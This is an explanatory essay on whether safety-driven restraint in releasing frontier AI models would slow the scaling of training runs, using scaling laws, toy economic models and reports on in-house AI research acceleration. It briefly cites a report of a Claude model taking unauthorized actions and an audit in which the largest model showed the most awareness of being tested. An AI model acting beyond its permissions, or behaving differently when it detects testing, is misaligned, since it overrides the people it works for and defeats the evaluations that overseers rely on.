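# Could safety-based restraint in releasing AI models slow the scaling of larger systems?

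## What does it mean to hold back a model, and how could that slow scaling?

Release restraint means withholding, delaying or limiting outside access to a trained AI model because its developer thinks the model is unsafe. Scaling means training successive models with more computation, usually with more parameters and data as well, to make them more capable. The same few companies do both, and the two seem to conflict. Larger models cost more to train, and developers may have less reason to keep paying for them if they cannot release the largest ones they already have.

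The debate goes back to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. By late 2026 it had become a practical matter. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate at OpenAI and Anthropic about whether to stop releasing future frontier models (models at or near the highest existing capability) and keep them for the companies' own use. Some people inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to train new models at all. A company could adopt either policy without the other, and the main difficulty is judging how far one would lead to the other.

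### What a training run costs, and when

A model of this kind consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), shape it for particular tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all these stages, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, for customers or for the developer itself.

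By a common approximation, pretraining a standard language model takes 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Inference takes roughly 2 × N FLOP per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain and about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it processes at inference.

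When the developer pays matters more than the exact numbers. The developer pays for training once, before anyone knows quite what the model can do, and pays for inference only as people use it. A decision to hold the model back comes after most of the training money is spent, so it can affect only the next training run, by leaving the developer with less money or by making another large model look like a worse investment. How much worse depends on the returns to scale, meaning how much extra capability or value the developer gets from extra training compute.

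### Degrees of release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) rejects the choice between "open" and "closed" as a false dichotomy and builds on the six-level scale in Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The levels are fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API access (an API lets outside software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Four degrees are enough to consider the effect on scaling.

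| Degree of release | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house use | Only the organisation that trained it | The developer | Yes |
| Limited release | Selected outside users | Usually the developer | Usually |
| Hosted public access | Anyone who signs up, through an app or API | The developer | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Every user who downloads them | No, once copies exist |

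In-house use is also called "internal deployment", which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The forum post *Staged release* explains that "deployment" often covers in-house use, while "release" requires a user outside the company. A company can therefore deploy a model for months without releasing it. In an example of limited release, Anthropic gave a chosen set of technology partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *The Deferral Trap*.

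A restricted model can still reach the public through products or leaks. Solaiman notes that even a fully closed system can be part of a commercial application, so a developer can sell some of what a model does without letting outsiders query it freely. Mills describes a similar idea under discussion in 2026, in which the strongest models would stay inside the companies and outsiders would benefit through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. Solaiman also cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose makers first offered only hosted access but whose weights leaked 12 days later.

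The meaning of "staged release" has changed. In 2019, OpenAI used the term for publishing GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from the smallest (124 million parameters) to the largest (1.5 billion). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives possible misuse, such as fake news and impersonation, as the reason for holding back the larger sizes.

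Most discussion now concerns models that users can reach only through an API, and *Staged release* finds no precise definition of the term in that setting. It can mean starting with a weaker version, with a small number of users, or with certain functions switched off, such as fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data). An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) used it to mean publishing research papers, then opening an API, and finally releasing the weights. Staging in the 2019 sense delays all outside use of the largest model. In the later senses, a developer can sell the largest model at once, to fewer customers or with fewer functions, and loses much less by agreeing to staged release.

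### Four decisions that are easy to confuse

All of these degrees concern who gets access to a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes schemes for graded release and controlled access as decisions that a developer makes "about its own interface". Whether to train the next model is a separate decision, but reports of AI companies "slowing down" tend to conflate the two. For instance, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) put releases to select partners, slower releases and paused training in a single list of what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing. There are four decisions to distinguish.

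Delaying release means outsiders get the model later. The developer can still count on some income from it, but that income will come later and probably be smaller, since rivals catch up in the meantime.

A developer that never releases a model earns no income from selling access to it. But its staff can still use the model, including to help build its successor.

Restricting in-house use stops a company from using a new model to improve later ones, at least for a while. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such pause, after limited in-house use of a long-running model revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a standing rule to wait 14 days before using a new model this way. In the meantime, work on the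 next training run can continue with the help of older models.

Delaying training is the only one of the four that slows scaling directly, and it need not involve any release restraint. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 while keeping its existing models on sale.

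OpenAI's rules make a similar separation. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as stages with their own protections. A single finding can lead to several restrictions at once, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports for the model Astra, but OpenAI still had to decide on each restriction.

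### From one release to the next training run

If holding back a release is to slow scaling, it has to work through something that the release would have supplied to the next training run. There are five candidates:

- Revenue. Customers pay for access, and the developer can spend the proceeds on chips, electricity and staff.
- Investment. Investors and lenders have more reason to finance a larger model when they can see people paying for the current one.
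- Prestige. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, describes a field in which publishing at a major conference brings status and better job prospects, and in which colleagues expect authors to make their software available. A laboratory that hides its best work has less of this to offer the people it wants to hire.
- User data. Conversations and corrections from users show the developer where a model fails, and the developer may be able to train on them.
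- Imitation. A release shows rivals what is possible and gives them something to copy. One way to copy is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In 2023 OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the wider danger that a release speeds up racing and AI timelines and lowers safety standards.

Imitation differs from the rest because it helps other companies train their models, and affects the original developer only when those companies start to catch up. Distillation also lets a developer earn money from a large model without releasing it. In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose that large laboratories be required to publish small models distilled from their biggest proprietary ones. A company could do the same for profit, selling the small model and keeping the large one to itself.

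Releasing a model can also slow scaling, because serving customers takes chips that could otherwise train models. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription in September 2026 because of the load from a model it had just released. Anthropic has similarly explained that it retires old models because the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in line with their number. Withholding a model avoids that load, so in the short run it could leave more hardware for the next training run, though it could also leave less money to buy hardware later.

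Companies have three other reasons to keep scaling even if they don't release the resulting models. The most important is probably the models' value in-house. Stix and colleagues argue that a company can use its best model to automate the work of its own AI researchers, which is its scarcest and most valuable labour. They expect this to help the leading company pull further ahead, and they think companies may reduce outside access for competitive advantage rather than safety. Some advanced systems might then only ever be used inside the company that made them.

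Existing commitments to pay for compute have a similar effect. A developer that has bought chips, or leased them for several years, owes the money whether or not it puts its models on sale. Running another training run then mostly means giving up other work those chips could have done, which is much easier to justify than paying the full price of the hardware.

Competition also affects scaling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), grants that commercial rivalry drives a real race to the bottom and that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. A developer that expects its rivals to train larger models has a reason to do so itself, even if it must keep the result in-house for now. Restraint by one company could therefore have quite different effects from a norm that binds all of them.

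One observable quantity that helps tell these possibilities apart is the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a developer's best in-house model and the best model the public can use. The gap widens if developers withhold models but keep scaling, whereas it should stop growing, or close once the delayed models come out, if restraint discourages the next training run. IAPS's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* warns that in-house systems may already be significantly ahead, and Mills's sources called the unreleased models of late 2026 far more powerful than the public ones. These accounts fit continued scaling better than a slowdown, although a gap at one moment cannot show how fast training would have gone without restraint.

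### Three meanings of "slower"

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute in the largest training run would normally grow fourfold every year.

A one-off delay makes later training runs happen later but doesn't change how fast their compute grows. If the compute used in the largest run doubles every six months, and every later run starts six months behind schedule, then the largest run on any later date will have half the compute it would otherwise have had. A six-week delay would reduce its compute by about 15%.

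If the compute used in the largest training run doubles each year instead of quadrupling, it reaches 8 times its starting level after three years instead of 64 times. Reaching 64 times then takes six years, and the lag keeps growing for as long as the lower rate lasts.

A halt keeps the largest training run at its present size. Capability can still rise, because researchers find ways to get more out of the same compute.

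Release delays can look like slower scaling even when training compute is growing as fast as before. If a developer holds every new model for six months but keeps training on its old schedule, the public sees each advance six months late.

People arguing about the pace of AI in 2026 have meant different things by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for slower improvement and adds that progress "will still seem fast". In the sequel, Amodei rejects a stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to halt as soon as possible, as a first step towards an international deal to slow down.

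A rule can also slow AI development less than it appears to. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) examines Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. In a forecasting model of how AI speeds up its own development, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had written of the value of gaining an extra year or two. The delay is so small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from a single forecasting model, but the mechanism is plausible and is relevant to release restraint too. A developer that withholds a model from the public but uses it freely in-house does not lose even those 60 days of research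 help. That kind of restraint would stop scaling only if a larger model were worth less to its developer than it cost to train.

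## What is a larger model worth if it is never released?

Researchers usually measure the benefit of extra training by the fall in loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Researchers look up this probability for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results to get the model's loss, or log-perplexity. Even an ideal predictor would have some loss, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next.

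### What ten times the compute buys

Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and the best-known formula for it comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results to one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss after pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the penalty for limited parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. The two penalties add up to the reducible loss, which is the only part that a bigger budget can lower.

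The original constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the published charts and found that the constants fitted them poorly, partly because the published values were rounded too heavily and partly because the fitting procedure stopped too early. Because of the early stop, Hoffmann and colleagues' equation recommended about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refitted equation recommends about 20, which matches the ratio they used to train Chinchilla, the model on which they tested their findings.

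| | E | A | α | B | β | Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 | 34% |

The last column follows from the others. With a fixed training budget of C = 6ND, a developer can have more parameters only by using fewer tokens. The best split is where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because moving compute between parameters and data then no longer lowers the loss. At that split, the two penalties shrink in proportion as the budget grows. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the reducible loss as proportional to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). With the refitted constants, γ is about 0.178. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or about 0.66, which cuts it by about a third.

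Under the refitted equation, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. At Chinchilla's budget of about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the equation gives a total loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the total to 1.92, and a hundred times lowers it to 1.89.

### Returns to scale in 2025 and 2026

The equation is now mostly of historical interest. It describes models trained with the methods and data of 2022, and it covers only pretraining.

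Doubts about scale were common for a while. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that better data and optimisation accounted for much of the improvement in performance, citing small models that beat much larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest big pretraining runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good training text.

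Those reports may have been right at the time, but they were a poor guide to 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) as a step towards shared safety limits. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on unseen text from OpenAI's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

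Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On this reading, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, and pretraining began improving quickly again only with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord worries that this pattern is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

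The chart plots loss against date, so neither the flat stretch nor the steep one shows the returns to compute. A fall in loss could come from a bigger training run or a better method. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on his article. As a result, he wrote, total training compute had become a much worse guide to a model's capability than the model's loss. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run.

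The word "most" allows for exceptions. Replying in the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov said the figure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

There is some independent evidence, though only at small scale, on where the better methods came from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and better model designs had the same effect as using 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 recipe with 2025 data needed about 1/44 of the compute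 to match the result of the 2019 versions.

Large training runs still matter, so restraint that kept them small would slow progress. Patel and Han think better model designs helped mainly by making much larger amounts of compute usable at all. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes the related point that many improvements do little in small runs and become more valuable as training compute grows. A developer that kept its runs small would get only part of the benefit of new methods, but it would still get some, so cutting training compute would not cut progress by the same proportion.

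### Small changes in loss can be worth a lot

Each increase in scale can add as much value as the last, even if it reduces loss by less. Customers pay for finished work, and small errors can ruin a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step it succeeds about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%.

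OpenAI's figures suggest something similar. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in much smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters. As loss fell, it took smaller and smaller improvements in loss to produce a given gain in accuracy on a broad set of tasks.

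Pretraining loss is only loosely related to capability, though. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Developers also cannot predict which abilities a given loss will bring. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

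A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger training run can predict its loss fairly well, but not how valuable the model will be. A developer that expects a small drop in loss to bring a large gain in ability could rationally pay for the run.

### A cost paid once, whoever uses the model

Suppose the value is there. Somebody still has to benefit from it, and this is where release comes in.

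Training a model takes the same amount of compute whether ten people use it or a million, so the training compute per use is small only if the model is used a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that the energy used to train a model is spread over its later use for inference and fine-tuning. Training takes about 6ND operations and inference about 2N per token, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training therefore takes about as much compute as running the finished model on 3D tokens, three times as many as it was trained on.

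The model in the earlier example has 100 billion parameters and is trained on ten trillion tokens. Training it uses as much compute as running it on 30 trillion tokens. If customers and staff together put 300 trillion tokens through it, training adds only 10% to the compute per token. If the developer withholds the model and its own staff use three trillion tokens, training takes ten times as much compute as running it. Total compute per token is then ten times as high as when the model is released, so each in-house token has to be worth ten times as much as the average token under release for the project to break even.

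A company that earns most of its revenue by selling access would lose most of the income that normally pays for a training run if it didn't release the model. This is the best economic argument that restraint would slow scaling.

It doesn't settle the matter, because some in-house tokens could be worth ten times as much as those customers use. A customer might use a model to tidy a spreadsheet, while its developer uses it to find a better way to train the next one. Drawing on a study by the evaluator METR, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. The result depends on how the value of a model divides between outside and in-house use.

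### A toy model of the developer's choice

Simple algebra shows how sensitive the answer is to that division. The example below uses invented numbers and leaves out a good deal, including whether the developer can borrow what it needs.

Let a developer choose the training compute C to maximise

(πr + i)C^a − cC

The first part is the model's value and the second is its cost, where c is the price of a unit of compute. The value of outside use is r and the value of in-house use is i, scaled so that r + i = 1. The share of outside value that remains under restraint is π, which is 1 with normal release and 0 if the developer never releases the model in any form. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets the returns to scale. With a = 0.5, ten times the compute makes a model about 3.2 times as valuable. Under the refitted scaling law, cutting reducible loss by a third then roughly triples a model's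 value. Nobody knows the true figure, but this one isn't absurd given how much recent models gained from small falls in loss.

The developer should keep adding compute until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives a(πr + i)C^(a−1) = c, and rearranging gives

C = (a(πr + i)/c)^(1/(1−a))

The best amount of compute is therefore proportional to (πr + i)^(1/(1−a)). With a = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the chosen compute is proportional to the square of the remaining value.

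A developer with r = 0.8 and i = 0.2 gets most of its value from customers. If restraint removes half of that customer value, 0.6 of the total remains, and the developer chooses 0.6² = 36% of the compute it would otherwise have used. If restraint removes all of the customer value, the developer chooses 0.2² = 4%. A developer with r = 0.4 and i = 0.6 gets most of its value in-house, so it still chooses 36% if it loses every customer.

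If the compute in the largest run would otherwise grow fourfold a year, a run cut to 36% of its normal size is about nine months behind schedule. With only twofold growth a year, it is about 18 months behind.

| Division of value | Outside value lost | Chosen compute | Delay at fourfold annual growth | Delay at twofold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside 0.8, in-house 0.2 | Half | 36% | 9 months | 18 months |
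| Outside 0.8, in-house 0.2 | All | 4% | 28 months | 56 months |
| Outside 0.4, in-house 0.6 | Half | 64% | 4 months | 8 months |
| Outside 0.4, in-house 0.6 | All | 36% | 9 months | 18 months |

The true growth rate is uncertain. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Any growth rate that outsiders calculate from such estimates is affected by the same error. The delays are best read as "months or a few years".

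In most real cases, the developer delays release, which loses far less revenue than never releasing. If a model would earn money evenly over 12 months and its developer holds it back for the first three, π is 0.75. The developer with r = 0.8 then chooses 64% of the compute it would choose without the delay, which puts it about four months behind schedule if compute grows fourfold a year. The loss is larger if the first months are the most profitable, which is likely when rivals catch up quickly.

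The delay in the table also happens only once. Whether training runs grow because of cheaper chips or more demand, restraint in this model makes every run smaller by the same factor. Runs would grow more slowly only if restraint became stricter with each new AI model, or if lost income left less to invest later. If the value of in-house use grows faster than the value of outside use, the developer gradually makes up the lost time.

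Somewhat surprisingly, losing outside value reduces a developer's compute more when scale pays well. With a = 0.7, losing half the outside value cuts the first developer's compute to 18% of normal, compared with 48% when a = 0.3. When returns fall off slowly, the last unit of compute is worth only slightly less than the first, so even a modest loss of value makes a large part of the run unprofitable. When returns fall off quickly, the developer would have stopped at around that size anyway.

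Better algorithms can also make large runs more attractive even as they make them less necessary, which Kaplan's statement might not suggest. If a new method makes each unit of compute as effective as two, the developer needs less compute for a given result but gets more from each unit it buys. With a = 0.5, the second effect is larger, and the best amount of compute doubles.

### Races and thresholds

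Under the smooth curve C^a, a slightly better model is worth slightly more. In practice, some of the value may go only to the developer with the best model.

Suppose two equal developers compete for one prize worth πr + i, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined compute. Each then does best by spending a quarter of the prize on compute, so spending is proportional to the prize rather than to its square, as it is without the race. If r = 0.8 and a norm of restraint halves the outside value for both developers, each chooses 60% of its normal compute, compared with 36% without the race. If the norm removes all the outside value, each chooses 20%, compared with 4%. If compute grows fourfold a year, the race shortens the delay from nine months to about four in the first case and from 28 months to about 14 in the second, because a developer that cuts its spending loses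 ground to the other.

How much a norm against release reduces the value of building a larger model first depends on what developers are competing for. The norm reduces that value if they are competing for customers, but barely does so if they are competing to be the first to automate AI research.

If a model's value depends on reaching a threshold, by contrast, restraint either leaves the training run at full size or stops it entirely. Suppose a model is worth nothing until it can do some particular thing, such as carry out research projects unaided, and that reaching this point costs half of what the model would be worth with normal release. The developer with r = 0.8 can lose half its outside value and still train the model at full size, because the remaining value of 0.6 exceeds the cost of 0.5. If it loses all its outside value, it keeps only 0.2 and cancels the run. The developer with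 i = 0.6 goes ahead in both cases.

Safety rules also create thresholds, since they usually apply only above some level of danger. A developer that expects to be unable to release a model above a certain size can instead train one just below it. In the toy model with a = 0.5, if a developer may release models up to a fixed size but must keep anything larger in-house, even a developer with i = 0.6 prefers to stay within the limit unless the limit is below 4% of the size it would otherwise choose.

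A line like this can limit model size for some time and then abruptly stop doing so. Suppose the line is at half the size the developer wants today, and the wanted size grows fourfold a year. The developer with i = 0.6 stays at the line for about 22 months, then jumps to a model nine times as large and keeps it in-house. The developer with i = 0.2 would stay at the line for about five years. Restraint in this case halts scaling for a while, and the halt lasts much longer when in-house value is small.

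Real thresholds for release are harder to stay under because they depend on what a model can do, which its developer may not know until after training, and better algorithms bring dangerous abilities to smaller models. A developer can also add safeguards to a large model instead of training a small one. Larger models may even be safer in some respects. 机器之心 describes an automated audit in which Anthropic scored four recent models for misaligned behaviour. The scores, where lower is better, fell steadily as the pretrained base grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested. If the pattern is real, a developer worried about misalignment could sometimes make a model easier to release by making it bigger.

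### Fewer users can mean more parameters

Losing outside users also changes what kind of model a developer should train with the money it has left.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. It ignores what happens afterwards. Larger models cost more to run, so a developer with many customers wants N to be small, and it will put up with extra training to get there. Sardana and colleagues worked out how far to go. They fixed the quality of the model and looked for the values of N and D that minimise training and inference compute together:

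6ND + 2N × (tokens processed at inference)

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer that wants a model as good as a 13-billion-parameter one trained by the standard rule, and expects to run it on two trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead would reduce total compute by 17%. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to run it on ten trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%. To check that small models keep learning for that long, the researchers trained 47 of them on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, though more slowly at the extremes than the scaling law predicts.

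Patel and Han say that commercial developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more data, relative to the models' size, than the standard rule recommends.

A developer with few users has less reason to train a smaller model on more data to reduce running costs. The 100-billion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens, or 100 tokens per parameter, is built for heavy use. Under the refitted scaling law, a model with about 240 billion parameters trained on 4.2 trillion tokens has the lowest loss for the same training budget. It costs 2.4 times as much to run, but its reducible loss is about 5% lower, a gain that would otherwise take about 30% more training compute.

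Restraint could therefore shrink the training budget while making the model larger. If the developer cuts its training compute by 64%, as in the toy model, and then trains for the lowest loss, it ends up with a model of about 142 billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. This model has 42% more parameters than the one for customers but is somewhat less capable. Anyone who judged the effect of restraint by parameter counts would conclude that scaling had sped up.

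For a heavily overtrained model, the effect could be much larger. If the scaling law holds that far out, moving from 100 times the standard ratio of data to parameters back to the standard ratio would lower the loss as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. That would more than make up for a cut to 36%. But the new model would have ten times as many parameters, so each token would take ten times as much compute to produce.

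The shift would probably be smaller in practice, because withholding a model from customers doesn't end inference. Staff still use it, and if its main value is in speeding up research, they may run many copies around the clock. Reinforcement learning also needs inference, because the model has to produce many attempts at each task before training can reward the good ones. Patel and Han give reinforcement learning and deployment as the two reasons developers overtrain, and restraint removes only part of the second. Sardana and colleagues calculate that the standard ratio is close to optimal only when a model processes far fewer tokens in use than in pretraining. A developer that uses its best model heavily in-house might never meet that condition.

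## How much do developers gain from using a model only in-house?

In-house use is already heavy. By October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. In principle, OpenAI could have sold that capacity instead, so its managers presumably think the researchers get at least that much value from it.

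Even so, researchers are a small market. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers who use an average of $5,000 of AI a day, with the heaviest users pulling that average well above the median. That would be $2.5 billion a year at list prices. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). To replace a year of sales at that rate, in-house use would have to be worth about 27 times its list price, or somewhat less after subtracting the cost of serving customers. Whether it could be worth that much depends mainly on how much it speeds up research.

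### Faster AI research

Researchers mostly use the models as coding agents, which write and run code, check the results and try again, sometimes for hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured how long the company's agents ran, sorted their output by type of research work, and used an AI classifier to judge whether they had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken.

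Before June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than OpenAI's research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and The Rundown AI reports an average of 5.7 per researcher for October. In October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

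Those averages hide wide differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

None of these figures shows how much faster the research itself went. Researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks suit an agent. The success rates in the September report exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than before. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI offers no proof that its research output grew as much as its agents' running time.

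Research as a whole almost certainly sped up less than the tasks that agents took on. Suppose agents make half the work in a 100-day project ten times faster. The other half still takes 50 days, so the project takes 55 days, about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast agents would only double the pace. At OpenAI, people still do most of the work of deciding what to try. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in the September report, and staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment. Those staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is the kind of help that matters most for scaling.

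The best estimate of the overall speed-up comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

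Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively guesses AI assistance accounts for about 80% of this acceleration. On a simple reading, AI assistance alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the estimate harder to trust, but they also suggest that Anthropic sees a lot of value in what it learns in-house.

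A developer deciding whether to scale up has to estimate what the next model would add beyond the current one. If the current in-house model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a larger one would make it 1.9 times as fast, the larger model adds only about 12%, and the developer has to weigh the whole cost of training it against that gain. New models may add more than this, since OpenAI's figures show success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months, but a doubling on individual tasks could still mean a small change in the pace of research.

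### A teacher for the models on sale

A developer can also use a withheld model to improve the smaller models it sells, through distillation. The large model, or teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a training text. The small model, or student, learns to match these probabilities, which give it more information than the single token that came next. The teacher can also write training examples or grade the student's answers.

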